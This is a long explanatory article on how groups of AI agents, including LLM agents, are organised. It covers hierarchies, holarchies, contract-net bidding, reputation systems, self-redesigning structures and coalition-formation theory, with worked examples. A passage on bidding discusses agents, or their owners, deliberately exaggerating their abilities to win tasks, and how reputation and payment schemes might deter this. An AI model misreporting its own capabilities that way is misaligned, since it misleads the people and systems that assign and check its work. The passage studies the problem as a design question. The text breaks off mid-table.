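# Between hierarchy and free collaboration: how groups of AI agents are organised and how agents change position in them

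## What lies between a fixed hierarchy and free collaboration

A multi-agent system is a group of programs, called agents, that act with some independence on a shared job or in a shared environment. Its organisation consists of the agents' roles, their relations and the authority some have over others. Computer scientists have studied such organisations since the late 1970s. For decades the agents followed hand-written rules, but since about 2023 many new ones have run on large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A designer can put agents under a fixed chain of command or let them collaborate as equals. Many designs fall between these two, with agents that rise and fall in rank, bid for open jobs, or form a group for one task and then split up.

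### LLM agents, and why one job may need several

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions, uses tools and exchanges messages to complete a task. The model itself only turns text into more text, so the software around it supplies the task, carries out its tool calls and keeps notes between steps. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) calls the model the agent's "cognitive engine" and the rest scaffolding. Everything the model uses at a given step must fit into its context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once.

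That window is a major reason to use several agents. In a long programming session, every file and abandoned idea stays in the window, which slows responses and raises the cost, as the AI company Anthropic explains in *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* (2026). A second agent starts with a clean window and returns only its result. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds that agents can specialise, work in parallel and compensate for one another's failures. But according to Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, several agents typically use three to ten times as many tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) as one agent on an equivalent task.

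Researchers disagree about whether using several agents is worth the drawbacks. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) argues for one agent at equal token budgets, on questions that require chaining several facts together, because a summary passed between agents can lose information about the task but cannot add any. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, reply that this argument holds only if an agent uses a long context as effectively as a short one. In their model, each step of a task is more likely to fail as the context grows, while each handoff to a fresh agent brings a fixed loss. In their illustrative example, the failure rate rises from about 1 per cent on the first step to 5 per cent by the twenty-second, and the loss is about 2 per cent per handoff. A single agent then completes twenty steps without error about 57 per cent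 of the time, compared with about 71 per cent for a relay of four agents doing five steps each.

They then measured both quantities on a bookkeeping task. The model predicted a crossover at ten steps, and the relay won at 20, 50 and 100. They ran nothing shorter than 20 steps, so the predicted crossover point is untested.

### The two ends of the range

An authority link exists when one agent's instructions oblige another to act, and not when they are advice the other may ignore. In a hierarchy, authority links run from the top down through one or more levels. In a flat team, which is what people usually mean by free collaboration, no agent has authority over another. The coordinator (also called the manager, orchestrator, lead or planner) is the agent that divides the work and assigns it to others. A coordination protocol is the set of rules for who acts when, what each agent sees, and who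 may decide or refuse.

Suppose six agents have to update a shop's invoicing program so it can bill in a second currency. The job requires changes to the database, the price calculation, the invoice page, the tests and the manual.

Under a chain of command, one agent reads the whole program, cuts the job into five parts and assigns each to a worker, which must do it and report back. If the invoice page needs a field that the database lacks, the request goes up to the coordinator and down again. The agents exchange few messages, and the coordinator has an overview of the whole job. But if it misreads the rounding rule, all five workers build the mistake into their parts. The workers' reports also fill the coordinator's context window, and shortening them may remove details that mattered. *A survey of multi-agent organizational paradigms* (Horling and Lesser, 2005), the standard survey of the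 older field, lists the same weaknesses: bottlenecks, lost detail and a single point of failure at the top. If the top agent fails, another can easily take its place, but the information the first had gathered is hard to recover.

In the flat team, all six agents read the request and a shared list of parts. Each picks a part, announces its choice and comments on the others' work. Losing an agent does little harm, but two agents may start on the price calculation at once while none takes the manual, and a disagreement about rounding lasts until one side gives way or the group votes. The number of pairs that may communicate also grows quickly. Six agents form 15 pairs, compared with five links in the chain of command, and thirty agents form 435. Moore (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems*, writes that groups without a leader generally survive failures well but have trouble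 behaving coherently as they grow.

### Three questions that separate the structures in between

A mixed structure combines some authority links or fixed rules with some freedom for agents to choose tasks, roles or partners. The six agents would have a mixed structure if the coordinator drew up the list of parts and the workers then claimed the ones they wanted. Overviews often classify control as centralised, decentralised or hybrid. Moore does this, and Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025) do it for LLM agents in *Contemporary Agent Technology*. But "hybrid" then covers structures with little in common, which can be better distinguished by asking three questions.

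The authority to give binding instructions may belong to one agent, to several agents with separate areas, or to none. In a heterarchy, no agent permanently ranks above the others, and the group decides who has authority case by case, for instance by bidding.

Structures differ in how long they last. Moore's example of a short-lived one is a platoon of self-driving cars that choose a leader for a stretch of road, after which each car controls itself again.

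Structures differ in whether an agent can change position while the structure is in use. A position is a place in the structure, with duties, authority and links to other agents that stay the same whoever fills it. A slot is an unfilled position or task. Mobility is the possibility of moving between positions, by promotion, demotion, election or the agent's own choice. Abbas, Shaheen and Amin (2015), in *Organization of Multi-Agent Systems*, note that roles can be set by the designer or emerge as the system runs. Mobility requires either that some roles emerge in this way or that the designer has written a rule for reassignment in advance.

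The answers vary independently. A market can run for years without anyone in command, and an emergency chain of command may last an hour.

### Nine forms from the older literature

Horling and Lesser describe nine basic forms and compounds of them. They do not sort the forms by these three questions, so the placement below is an interpretation of their descriptions.

| Form | Who may give binding instructions | How long it lasts | Can an agent change position? |
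|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy | The agent directly above, down a tree | Usually as long as the system | Not in the strict form |
| Holarchy | The larger unit sets the task, the smaller unit chooses the method | Usually long, though some units exist for one order | Sometimes, when units regroup |
| Coalition | Usually nobody inside it; one agent may represent the group | Until its purpose ends | By joining or leaving |
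| Team | Varies; a loose hierarchy often forms inside | Until the team reaches its goal | Yes, roles shift with events |
| Congregation | Nobody; similar agents gather to find partners | Long, with no single goal | By moving to another congregation |
| Society | No single agent; shared rules bind every member | Possibly longer than any member | By entering, leaving or taking another role |
| Federation | A delegate, to which members cede some autonomy | Long, through a stream of tasks | Members come and go; the delegate's position is separate |
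| Market | Nobody commands, but the auctioneer's choice of winner binds bidders | Long for the market, short for each deal | Each winning bid fills a slot |
| Matrix | Several managers at once | Often one permanent manager and others for a single task | The agent stays put while its managers change |

The survey's "team" is a group whose members have committed themselves to a joint goal. It may well have leaders, so it is not the same as a flat team. *A Comprehensive Survey on Context-Aware Multi-Agent Systems* (Du, Thudumu and colleagues, 2024) lists "flat" as a separate, tenth form.

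A holarchy is a nested structure whose units run themselves within limits and also serve as parts of a larger unit. The writer Arthur Koestler coined the word "holon" for such a unit in 1967, from the Greek for "whole" and "part". The six agents could form two holons, one for the database and the price calculation and one for everything a customer or programmer reads. Anyone who asks the first holon for a correct total in euros doesn't need to know how it will do the work, and the holon can change its method without asking permission. Because outsiders don't know which methods the holons use, they find it hard to predict how the whole holarchy will perform. Horling and Lesser place holarchies strictly between the two extremes, since holons with no autonomy would form a plain hierarchy and holons with complete autonomy would be an unorganised crowd.

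A coalition is a group of agents formed for one purpose and dissolved when that purpose is served. It is worthwhile when the members can achieve more together, after subtracting the effort of organising, than the sum of what each could achieve alone. Finding the best division into groups is hard, even setting aside whether the members would stay in them. Six agents can be divided in 203 different ways, and the number rises steeply as agents join. One result in the survey, from Sandholm and colleagues, shows that a much smaller search can still guarantee a fraction of the optimum. For six agents, the best of the 32 arrangements that leave the group undivided or split it in two is worth at least a sixth of the optimum. This guarantee is weak, and even the reduced search doubles with every extra agent.

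In a matrix, an agent answers to more than one manager. MACRON, an information-gathering system from the 1990s, gave each searching agent a permanent manager for its type of source and a second manager for the user's current query. The permanent manager could then lend out only the agents that a query needed. Managers' demands can conflict, as in a network of sensors for tracking moving targets, where three or more managers could request the same sensor at once. The network used a fixed ranking (tracking a known target came before scanning for new ones), had the sensor alternate between equally ranked requests, and had the managers negotiate any remaining conflicts directly. An agent that writes tests for both the database and the invoice page would need similar rules.

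Horling and Lesser conclude that the best form of organisation depends on the goals, resources and environment. Hierarchies suit large jobs that divide cleanly, but they develop bottlenecks when agents have little spare capacity. Good coalitions are hard to form quickly or in a large population. Even one form can involve trade-offs. In a simulated hierarchy for thousands of sensors, fewer levels gave more accurate results, but more levels put less load on each agent. Hierarchies, teams, coalitions and markets were the most popular forms among researchers, though this mainly reflects what people found worth building. Anthropic's current advice for LLM agents, in *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), is to start with the simplest pattern that could work.

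### Separating the position from the agent

Promotion makes sense only if a position exists apart from its holder. Hübner, Sichman and Boissier (2002) state that separation most clearly in *A Model for the Structural, Functional, and Deontic Specification of Organizations*. Their language, MOISE+, lets a designer specify an organisation before any agent joins it. A role in MOISE+, which corresponds closely to a position, is a set of constraints that an agent accepts when it enters a group.

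Three kinds of link connect roles. An acquaintance link lets the holder of one role keep information about the holder of another, a communication link lets it send messages to the other, and an authority link lets it control the other. An authority link implies a communication link, which in turn implies an acquaintance link. The designer also sets how many agents may hold each role, and one agent may hold two roles only if the specification declares them compatible. In the paper's example of a football team, the leader has authority over all players and may also play as a back because those two roles are compatible.

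Duties are defined separately, in terms of missions, which are sets of goals an agent can commit itself to. A permission allows the holder of a role to take on a mission during stated periods, and an obligation requires it to. Every obligation includes the permission. For example, the goalkeeper is permitted, but not obliged, to start a rehearsed attack. If it does, the backs, middles and attackers are obliged to play their parts. An agent can therefore trigger obligations for others without being their permanent superior.

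In the invoicing job, the authority links would run from the role "coordinator" to the role "worker", whichever agents hold them. If the agent on the database does well and takes over as coordinator, it exchanges its old links and duties for new ones, and nobody has to redesign the structure or rebuild the agent. MOISE+ has no "new Role()" command that would create an agent to fill a role. Instead, existing agents decide whether to accept a role. Hübner and colleagues don't specify how an agent comes to obey the rules once it has accepted, a gap that matters a good deal for LLM agents.

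### What changes when the agents are language models

In the 1990s, an overloaded agent could already clone itself onto an idle machine and give the clone part of its work. Copying an LLM agent is far easier, since it takes only another call to the same model with the same text. This weakens one common reason for promotion, which is to put a scarce ability where it matters most. Six copies of one model have the same ability and differ mostly in what each has read and done so far. They also tend to make the same mistakes, so their six votes carry less information than six independent ones. Ranking by merit is more useful in groups that mix different models, because their members differ in ability.

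An LLM agent changes role when it receives a new prompt, the text that tells the model what to do. In the experiments of *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, the specialist workers all received the same template, with blanks for the role's name and instructions. Promoting an agent can therefore take only a paragraph of text, but the new role may bind the agent less firmly than in older systems. Those systems expressed an obligation as a logical rule that the agent's program processed directly, and monitoring agents could punish violations. Bădică and colleagues contrast this with LLM agents, whose norms come from prompts and training and whose replies to the same prompt can differ. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) goes further and rejects the older definition of a norm for LLMs, because that definition presupposes a mechanism that the designer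 built into the agent. If one agent's authority over another exists only in a prompt, the second agent will at best have a strong tendency to obey. The authority becomes firm when the surrounding software enforces it, for example by blocking a worker from editing files outside its part of the work.

Finally, an LLM agent's role instruction changes what it writes as well as what it is allowed to do. An agent that reads "you are a junior tester" may raise fewer objections than one that reads "you are the lead", even if both have the same powers. Anyone who compares a group with a leader to a group without one is therefore changing both the authority links and the wording of the instructions.

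### What each kind of evidence can show

A protocol design specifies who sends which message and when. It can establish that a procedure is complete and sometimes that it always ends, but not that agents do better work under it or that an LLM will follow it. Theory gives exact results about a simplified world. Anchan and Sen are unusually careful to separate what they proved from what they assumed, measured and interpreted; their theorems apply to real models only as far as the assumptions hold. Simulations, in which simple programmed agents play out a rule many times, can handle situations too complicated for a proof. Their weakness is that the results depend on the behaviour the programmer wrote in. If simulated workers are programmed to lose their skill on promotion, the simulation can show what follows, but not whether real agents lose theirs.

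Controlled experiments with LLM agents test the question most directly, since they can hold the model and the task fixed and vary only the structure. But the change of wording described above often spoils the comparison, as do unequal token budgets, which let one structure win simply by using more tokens. The results are also specific to the models tested, and a structure that made up for a weakness in last year's model may not help this year's. Working systems show that a structure can handle real work at scale, but their builders rarely run the same job under two structures, and failed designs are seldom written up. Economic arguments use costs and incentives to predict what companies will choose over years, which no experiment can test. Most of them start from human firms, where hiring is slow and good managers are hard to find, and neither constraint applies in the same way to agents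 that anyone can copy.

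## Protocols that fill open positions by negotiation

When agents can change position, there must be a rule for who gets an open one. One of the earliest such rules for computer agents is the contract net, in which agents with work to hand out announce it and agents with time to spare bid for it. FIPA, a body that sets standards for agents, later adopted a version, and designers of LLM agents still build on the contract net.

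### The contract net

Smith (1980) designed the Contract Net Protocol for networks of processors with no shared memory or central controller. Each task has a manager, which monitors the work and uses the result, and a contractor, which does the work. These roles are not assigned in advance. Any agent can hold either, and an agent often manages one task while serving as the contractor for another.

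Smith's example is a network of sensors that maps vehicle traffic. One manager has plenty of processing power but no sensors, so it needs data from other agents. It broadcasts an announcement with four fields: a short description of the task, the conditions a bidder must meet (having a sensor and being in area A), the facts a bid should contain (the bidder's position and the name and type of each sensor), and a deadline.

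An idle sensor agent that meets the conditions ranks the announcements it has received by distance and bids on the one from the nearest manager, because short distances cause fewer communication problems. It holds its bid until just before that manager's deadline, in case it hears from a closer one. The manager then chooses among the bids it receives, using a different ranking because it needs several types of sensor spread over its area.

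The award specifies which of its sensors the winner should use. The contractor sends interim reports if the manager wants them, and a final report with the result. A manager can make the award as soon as a satisfactory bid arrives. If the deadline passes without one, the manager can take the best bid received, wait a while, or announce the task again. The manager also re-announces the task if the contractor breaks down.

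When no agent answers an announcement, the manager cannot tell whether every agent is busy, the idle ones rank other tasks higher, or no agent meets the conditions. Announcing again may help in the first two cases but not in the last. Smith therefore let the manager demand an immediate answer ("busy", "ineligible" or "low ranking"), after which it can wait, loosen its conditions or do the task itself.

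### How bidding produces a hierarchy

A contractor may split its task and announce the parts, which makes it the manager of whoever wins them. Suppose one of the six agents in the invoicing example holds the whole job and announces five parts. Another agent wins the invoice page, finds that it also needs new tax notices, and puts those out to bid. Once a third agent wins the notices, the group has a three-level chain of command that no designer planned. A manager can end a contract with one message, and the contractor must then end every subcontract under it, but this authority covers only the contracted task. The third agent could at the same time be the second agent's manager for the manual, and each relationship ends with its contract.

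An agent therefore rises in a contract net by winning a task and then dividing it among other agents. The manager judges bids by fitness for the task, and the protocol doesn't test whether the winner can divide work or compare other agents' bids well. This matters if LLM agents can be good at a task but bad at managing others, as people often are.

Smith thought the protocol best suited to jobs that break into fairly large and independent subtasks, because each round of bidding requires messages. *COALESCE* (Bhatt, Del Rosario and colleagues, 2025) still lists heavy message traffic among the protocol's main weaknesses in large systems. Smith described ways to reduce this traffic. A manager that has already chosen an agent can skip the bidding and send it a directed award, which the agent may refuse with a reason. When nearly every agent is busy, task announcements only add traffic, so idle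 agents announce their availability instead and managers match them with waiting tasks. Idle agents also make the first move when they claim work from a shared task list.

### Why the order of awards matters

In his protocol, Smith tentatively chose to make bids binding and to let an agent have several open at once. An agent may therefore win several tasks and queue them while other agents sit idle. He considered letting winners refuse tasks, but this would add at least one message to every transaction. He also considered limiting each agent to one open bid, but this would leave agents waiting for answers.

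A further weakness comes from making each award separately. Suppose a group has two slots, tester and writer, and three agents that would score as follows:

| Agent | Score as tester | Score as writer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 8 |
| B | 8 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 4 |

The manager announces the tester slot first, and A wins it with 9. C then wins the writer slot with 4 to B's 3, for a total of 13. The best assignment, with B as tester and A as writer, totals 16. A is only one point better than B as a tester but four points better than C as a writer, and the bids for the tester slot didn't include that second difference. If the manager had announced the writer slot first, A would have won it, B would have become the tester, and the total would have been 16.

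The bad assignment is hard to repair afterwards because any single swap or replacement lowers the total. If A and C swap slots, the total falls to 10. If B replaces A as tester or C as writer, it falls to 12. To reach 16, A has to replace C as writer while B takes over as tester.

This is why later protocols let agents revise bids before the award, release tasks they have won, or exchange them. But the right to release a task isn't enough. A would give up a slot where it scores 9 for one where it scores 8, and has no reason to do so unless it cares about the total or someone compensates it. B could compensate both A and C, because its gain of eight points covers A's loss of one and C's loss of four.

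A coordinator that knew all six scores could compare the six possible assignments and pick the best, and fast methods exist for much larger cases. A contract net has no such coordinator, and its tasks may arrive at different times from different managers, so it can miss the best assignment, as it did here by three points.

### Bids that LLM agents can revise

*Multi-Agent Scheduling with LLM-Assisted Contract Net Negotiation for Stream Processing* (Lajili and Brahmi, 2026) extends the contract net to several rounds. The setting is mobile edge computing, where clusters of computers near the users process continuous streams of data, such as those from heart monitors. When one cluster is overloaded, its agent announces a stream to move, and the agents of neighbouring clusters either offer to take it or refuse.

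Ordinary software then discards every offer that breaks a hard limit on memory, bandwidth or delay. In the classical protocol the award would come next, but here, if the remaining offers are close or one is uncertain, the announcing agent first discloses more about the stream, such as a workload forecast or a reliability warning, and the remaining bidders can revise or withdraw. After at most three rounds, the software awards the stream to the feasible bidder with the highest score on a fixed formula. The language model writes and interprets the messages but doesn't decide whether a cluster has capacity for the stream.

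Lajili and Brahmi tested their system on 1,000 records of real AI workloads from the Chinese company Alibaba, to which they added deadlines, priorities and other requirements. They simulated a 300-second spike in load, divided into 30 windows, 23 of which triggered a move. They compared their system, which used GPT-4o mini, with a one-round protocol and a multi-round protocol that both ran on fixed rules.

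| Version | Share that missed the deadline | Utility | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round, fixed rules | 53% | 1.11 | 92 |
| Several rounds, fixed rules | 37% | 1.03 | 184 |
| Several rounds, with an LLM | 3% | 1.61 | 276 |

The LLM version spent about 84 seconds on model reasoning, or 3.6 seconds per move, which is a long time when the streams are urgent. It also received qualitative information that the other versions lacked, so Lajili and Brahmi don't attribute the gain to the model alone.

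In a second test, up to 20 agents handled up to 12 requests at once. The one-round version resolved none of the conflicts between requests. At the largest size, the rule-based multi-round version resolved 86 per cent and the LLM version 91 per cent. The LLM's advantage in utility shrank from 22 per cent with five agents to 4 per cent with 20. Much of the improvement in resolving conflicts may come from reserving capacity rather than from revising bids. Both multi-round versions reserved capacity after each award, while the one-round version apparently did not, so it could award the same capacity twice. A one-round protocol that reserved capacity might do nearly as well, but Lajili and Brahmi didn't test one.

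The third test isolates the effect of extra rounds better, because it held the model fixed. On 25 cases with known answers, a larger model chose the right destination 71 per cent of the time in one round and 88 per cent in several, but the extra rounds nearly tripled the number of tokens used. The rule-based multi-round version reached 82 per cent. Elsewhere the paper reports 84 per cent for what looks like the same multi-round LLM run, with identical time and token counts, which would cut the LLM's lead over the rules from six points to two. With only 25 cases and one run each, neither lead is strong evidence that the LLM version is better.

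*LLM-X* (Lorenzoni, Alencar and Cowan, 2026) adapts the contract net to personal assistants that each act for a different user. Agents connect through gateways, which check their identity and reject any message that doesn't fit a fixed format. One agent issues a call for proposals, others reply with offers, and an interchangeable policy determines when the first agent may choose. In the tests, that agent took the first valid offer under the medium policy and waited for all offers under the high policy. Smith had left this choice to each manager.

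The tests used 5, 9 and 12 bidders, which were scripted Python programs, not language models. Typical delays were a few milliseconds, far shorter than a live model would need to write an offer, so the results concern the message system and not the quality of negotiation. Lorenzoni and colleagues conclude in their abstract that stricter policies increase delay and message volume, but their two-hour runs showed the opposite: the high policy averaged 6.0 milliseconds per round and 1,548 offers in total, against 8.35 milliseconds and 1,740 offers for the medium policy. The two-minute runs under the high policy recorded no acceptances, so no agent filled a slot in those runs.

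The rules alone guarantee that Lajili and Brahmi's negotiation stops after three rounds and never awards a stream to a cluster whose recorded capacity is too small. Reading the rules carefully can also reveal flaws, such as that Smith's basic procedure could repeat an announcement for ever if no agent was eligible. His compulsory answers cover that case. Only experiments can show whether bidding brings enough benefit to justify the messages it requires, and researchers have run some in factory scheduling.

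### When a bid is a model's estimate of its own ability

Smith's sensor agents bid with facts about their position and equipment, but an LLM agent that bids for the writer slot has to predict how well it will write. Bhatt and colleagues note that LLM agents' skills are often qualitative and that how well the agents perform them varies from one attempt to the next. This makes it harder to compare bids and to judge whether a contractor has done what it promised. Google's Agent2Agent protocol, from 2025, has each agent publish an "Agent Card", a standard file that lists its skills. A manager can learn from the card that an agent offers to write manuals, but not how good the manuals are.

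A wrong bid does the same damage whether it is an honest mistake or a deliberate exaggeration by an agent (or its owner) that gains from winning. In the slot example, if C claims that it would score 10 as a writer, even a coordinator that compares every assignment will choose A as tester and C as writer, for an apparent total of 19 but a real total of 13.

In Lajili and Brahmi's 25 cases, which covered five models and six styles of prompt, LLM bidders' decisions to offer or refuse matched the reference answers only 48 to 68 per cent of the time, although the bidders had tools for checking their own capacity. The rule-based version matched them 64 per cent of the time, so the cases may have been hard. The final choice of destination was correct more often, 68 to 100 per cent of the time, presumably because comparing several bids and checking them against hard limits caught many of the errors.

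Software can run a check like that before the award because spare memory is measurable, but it can't measure the quality of a manual that no agent has written yet. For work like the manual, the manager can set a trial task, rely on the bidder's record, or inspect the finished work and re-announce the task if the work is poor.

In *Towards Transparent and Incentive-Compatible Collaboration in Decentralized LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue that agents without rewards or penalties have no motive to report their abilities honestly. Their system ranks bidders by reputation, match between skills and task, and current workload, then updates each agent's reputation and recorded skills according to its performance. It stores these records on a blockchain, a shared ledger whose past entries are very hard to alter unnoticed. In a 50-round simulation with GPT-4 agents, task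 completion improved and the agents began to specialise.

The blockchain does little to establish whether a claim is true. Agents declare their own skills when they register, and the system later compares these declarations with the task's requirements, so an agent that falsely claims a required skill can pass the check. Detecting the false claim depends on feedback about the agent's work, which a person or program still has to grade reliably.

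Building reputations also requires trying agents whose quality is uncertain. In Bhatt and colleagues' system, an agent decides whether to do a subtask itself or buy it from an outside agent. On 240 real tasks with GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the system cut costs by 20.3 per cent when it sometimes chose at random instead of taking the option that looked best, but by only 1.9 per cent without these random choices. A plausible explanation is that an agent can't discover that its first estimate of an unfamiliar contractor was wrong unless it tries that contractor. The drawback is that some work goes to contractors that look worse and sometimes are. A software agent's reputation can also mislead because its owner can replace the model behind a well-regarded name, or register a new name after a bad run.

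Payments can discourage exaggeration more directly. Bhatt and colleagues describe Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auctions, in which each winner pays for the effect its participation has on the others, which makes honest bidding its best strategy. For claims about ability, the payment has to depend on the measured result. Suppose each agent receives the group's actual total minus the best total the group could have reached without it. If everyone is honest, C gets 16 − 16 = 0. If C claims 10 and wins the writer slot, it gets 13 − 16 = −3. C therefore loses three points by lying, if the others are honest and someone measures the results correctly. This doesn't prevent honest mistakes, because an agent that wrongly expects to score 10 will bid 10 under any payment rule.

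### Structures that redesign themselves

A contract net builds a new hierarchy for every large task, whereas agents that use organisational self-design have a lasting structure and change it when it stops working well. *The Use of Meta-Level Control for Coordination in a Distributed Problem Solving Network* (Corkill and Lesser, 1983) is early work on a top-down version, in which one powerful agent monitors the whole group and imposes a new structure on it. *An Organizational Self-Design Model for Organizational Change* (So and Durfee, 1993) divides the process into four steps: monitor performance, design alternatives, evaluate them along with the present structure, and implement the best. The process typically starts when performance falls past a threshold. The alternatives may differ in how they divide the task, how many agents take part, who does what, and who communicates with whom.

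The evaluation step requires a way to predict how a structure will perform before anyone builds it. So and Durfee worked this out for a deliberately simple task, adding N numbers. One agent needs time τ per number, and a message takes time δ. A single agent finishes in Nτ. In a flat hierarchy, one supervisor gives two numbers to each of N/2 workers and adds up their answers. In a tall one, every agent above the bottom level splits its share between two subordinates. When messages are faster than additions (δ < τ), the times are:

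- Flat hierarchy: 2δ + (N + 4)τ/2
- Tall hierarchy: 2δ(log₂N − 1) + 2τ log₂N

The flat hierarchy's time grows in proportion to N because the supervisor must add all the workers' answers itself, while the tall hierarchy's time grows only with the logarithm of N. So and Durfee derive separate formulas for slow messages. The table shows the results of both sets of formulas for 32 numbers, with τ as the unit of time.

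| Speed of messages | One agent | Flat hierarchy (17 agents) | Tall hierarchy (31 agents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast (δ = 0.5) | 32 | 19 | 14 |
| Slow (δ = 5) | 32 | 88 | 66 |

If messages slow down tenfold, a group in the tall hierarchy should hand the whole job to one agent. A single agent also does better when the job involves only four numbers, even if messages are fast.

So and Durfee acknowledge that their model assumes independent subtasks, no uncertainty and an unlimited supply of agents, and that it measures success only by response time. The tall hierarchy's response time of 14 units is less impressive given that it requires 31 agents. In preliminary results, the method successfully predicted response times for a system of agents that monitor a computer network.

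Their formulas also omit the work of switching structures, which involves transferring each task to its new agent while the group keeps working. With fast messages, moving from one agent to the tall hierarchy saves 18 units per job. If the switch takes 90 units, the group breaks even after five jobs. If messages slow down again before then, it would have been better not to switch.

Agents can also reorganise locally, without anyone seeing the whole group. In *An Organizational Approach to Adaptive Production Systems* (Ishida, Yokoo and Gasser, 1990), an overloaded agent splits in two, and agents merge when the load lightens, which frees processors for other users. These agents were sets of if-then rules, which are easy to divide. Splitting an LLM agent would mean deciding how to divide its notes between the two new agents, and merging two would mean fitting both histories into one context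 window.

In *Decentralized Approaches for Self-Adaptation in Agent Organizations*, Kota, Gibbins and Jennings let agents change their relations but not their number. Two agents may be related as acquaintances, as peers that interact occasionally, or as superior and subordinate. In the simulation, a task requires several services, and agents pass parts of it to one another. They use only the history of their own interactions to decide when to add or drop a relation. For instance, an agent that keeps reaching a useful colleague through a third party might form a direct authority relation with that colleague.

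Kota and colleagues found that these organisations reached 70 to 90 per cent of the performance of an idealised central allocator, and did 10 to 60 per cent better than the best earlier decentralised methods. The results cover groups with fixed and changing membership, in both stable and changing conditions. A real central allocator might outperform them by less, because it would have to gather its information first and could become a bottleneck.

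Local reorganisation can spread through the whole group. As So and Durfee point out, one agent's change affects the performance of its neighbours, which may then change too. There is no guarantee that these changes will stop. If agents split at 60 per cent load and merge at 55, a small fluctuation could keep them splitting and merging indefinitely, losing working time with each change. A wider gap between the two thresholds prevents this, but makes the group slower to respond to real changes in conditions.

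## The theory of temporary groups

A contract net fills one slot at a time, and each bid describes one agent. Some jobs need several agents at once, and each agent's contribution then depends on who else takes part. Game theorists study this problem as coalition formation. They ask which temporary groups would be best, how hard it is to find them, and whether their members would stay.

### Values, partitions and shares

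The theory gives every possible group a value, usually what the group could earn minus its costs. A partition puts every agent in exactly one group, and its value is the sum of its groups' values. *Coalition structure generation with worst case guarantees* (Sandholm, Larson and colleagues, 1999) distinguishes three jobs: finding a good partition, working out how each group should do its work, and dividing each group's proceeds among its members. These jobs affect one another, because an agent's choice of group depends on the share it expects to get there.

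Take three agents, a, b and c. Each earns 2 alone. The pairs ab, ac and bc earn 7, 6 and 5, and all three together earn 8. If the members of each group share equally, the five possible partitions look like this:

| Partition | Total value | a gets | b gets | c gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone alone | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| ab together, c alone | 9 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2 |
| ac together, b alone | 8 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
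| bc together, a alone | 7 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| All three together | 8 | 2.67 | 2.67 | 2.67 |

The best partition groups a with b and leaves c alone, because c earns 2 by itself but would add only 1 to the pair's earnings. If merging groups never reduced total earnings, one big group would always be best and no search would be needed. Sandholm and colleagues note that most earlier research assumed merging was never harmful, and object that larger groups are also harder to coordinate.

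### Why exact search fails

The number of partitions grows much faster than the number of agents. A newcomer can join any existing group or start its own, so each partition of the old agents produces several new ones.

| Agents | Possible groups | Possible partitions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 5 |
| 6 | 63 | 203 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 115,975 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | about 52 trillion |

Sandholm and colleagues thought it impractical to list every partition for more than about 15 agents. Better exact methods avoid the list by working up from small groups to large ones. For each group, they check whether it is worth more whole or split in two, using the best results already found for the two parts. In each check, an agent is in the first part, in the second part or outside the group, so n agents require roughly 3ⁿ steps, or about 3.5 billion for 20 agents.

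*Subspace-Focused Search Method for Optimal Coalition Structure Generation* (Taguelmimt, Aknine and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that saves time by splitting only groups of certain sizes, chosen so that the search still covers every way of dividing the agents into groups. In the worst case it took 1 second for 20 agents and 7.9 seconds for 22, compared with 3.7 and 24.7 seconds for an older method. If the time keeps tripling with each extra agent, 30 agents will take about 14 hours and 40 nearly a century. Exact search is therefore practical for the handful of agents in most LLM teams, but not for hundreds.

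Larger groups need approximate methods. The classic ones come from *Methods for task allocation via agent coalition formation* (Shehory and Kraus, 1998), which won an influential-paper award in 2014. Unlike in the problem above, each group must also be matched to a task. The agents run the algorithms themselves, without a central planner, and have a usable answer whenever they stop. Shehory and Kraus proved limits on how far the result can fall short of the best one. They covered groups with no shared members, overlapping groups, tasks that must be done in a certain order, and systems that agents enter and leave during the work.

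Approximate methods often save time by capping the size of a group. Twenty agents can form about a million groups, but only 1,350 with three members or fewer. A greedy method then picks the group with the highest value per member, removes its members from the pool, and repeats. In the three-agent example, it picks ab first, which leaves c alone, and so finds the best partition. Like a contract net, it can go wrong when an early choice uses up an agent that would add more value to a later group. *Near-Optimal Coalition Structures in Polynomial Time* (2025) also uses greedy steps, as well as an optimisation method that replaces the yes-or-no choice of groups with an easier problem.

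Sandholm and colleagues' guarantee, described earlier, also improves quickly at first. For six agents, checking the first 32 partitions guarantees at least a sixth of the optimum. Checking one more, the partition in which every agent is alone, raises the guarantee to a third.

### Who may join and who may leave

The best division of agents into groups may not last if the agents are free to move. The idea that people care which group they belong to, and not only what they receive, goes back to *Hedonic Coalitions* (Greenberg and Dreze, 1980). In the simplest version, called a hedonic game, an agent cares only about who is in its own group. *The Stability of Hedonic Coalition Structures* (Bogomolnaia and Jackson, 2002) studies which divisions last in such games.

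A partition is Nash-stable if no single agent would gain by moving to another existing group or working by itself. The other agents don't have to agree to the move. In the example, the partition with a and b together and c alone is not Nash-stable. If c joins the pair, its earnings rise from 2 to 2.67, while those of a and b each fall from 3.5 to 2.67 and the total falls from 9 to 8. The only Nash-stable partition is all three together.

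Under individual stability, the members of a group can refuse a newcomer who would make any of them worse off. Admitting c would make both a and b worse off, so they refuse it, and the best partition stays in place.

Refusal protects the best partition only once it exists. If all three agents start out together, neither a nor b gains by leaving alone, since each would drop from 2.67 to 2. To gain, they have to leave as a pair. A partition is core-stable if no set of agents could form a new group in which all of them are better off. The partition that keeps all three together is therefore not core-stable, but the one that pairs a with b and leaves c alone is.

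Karakaya (2011), in *Hedonic coalition formation games*, sets out four combinations of rules for entry and exit. Applied to the three agents, with moves by one agent at a time, they give different results:

| Leaving | Joining | Karakaya's illustration | Stable partitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | Free | Moving between EU countries | All three together (8) |
| Free | Needs approval | A club | ab with c alone (9); all three together (8) |
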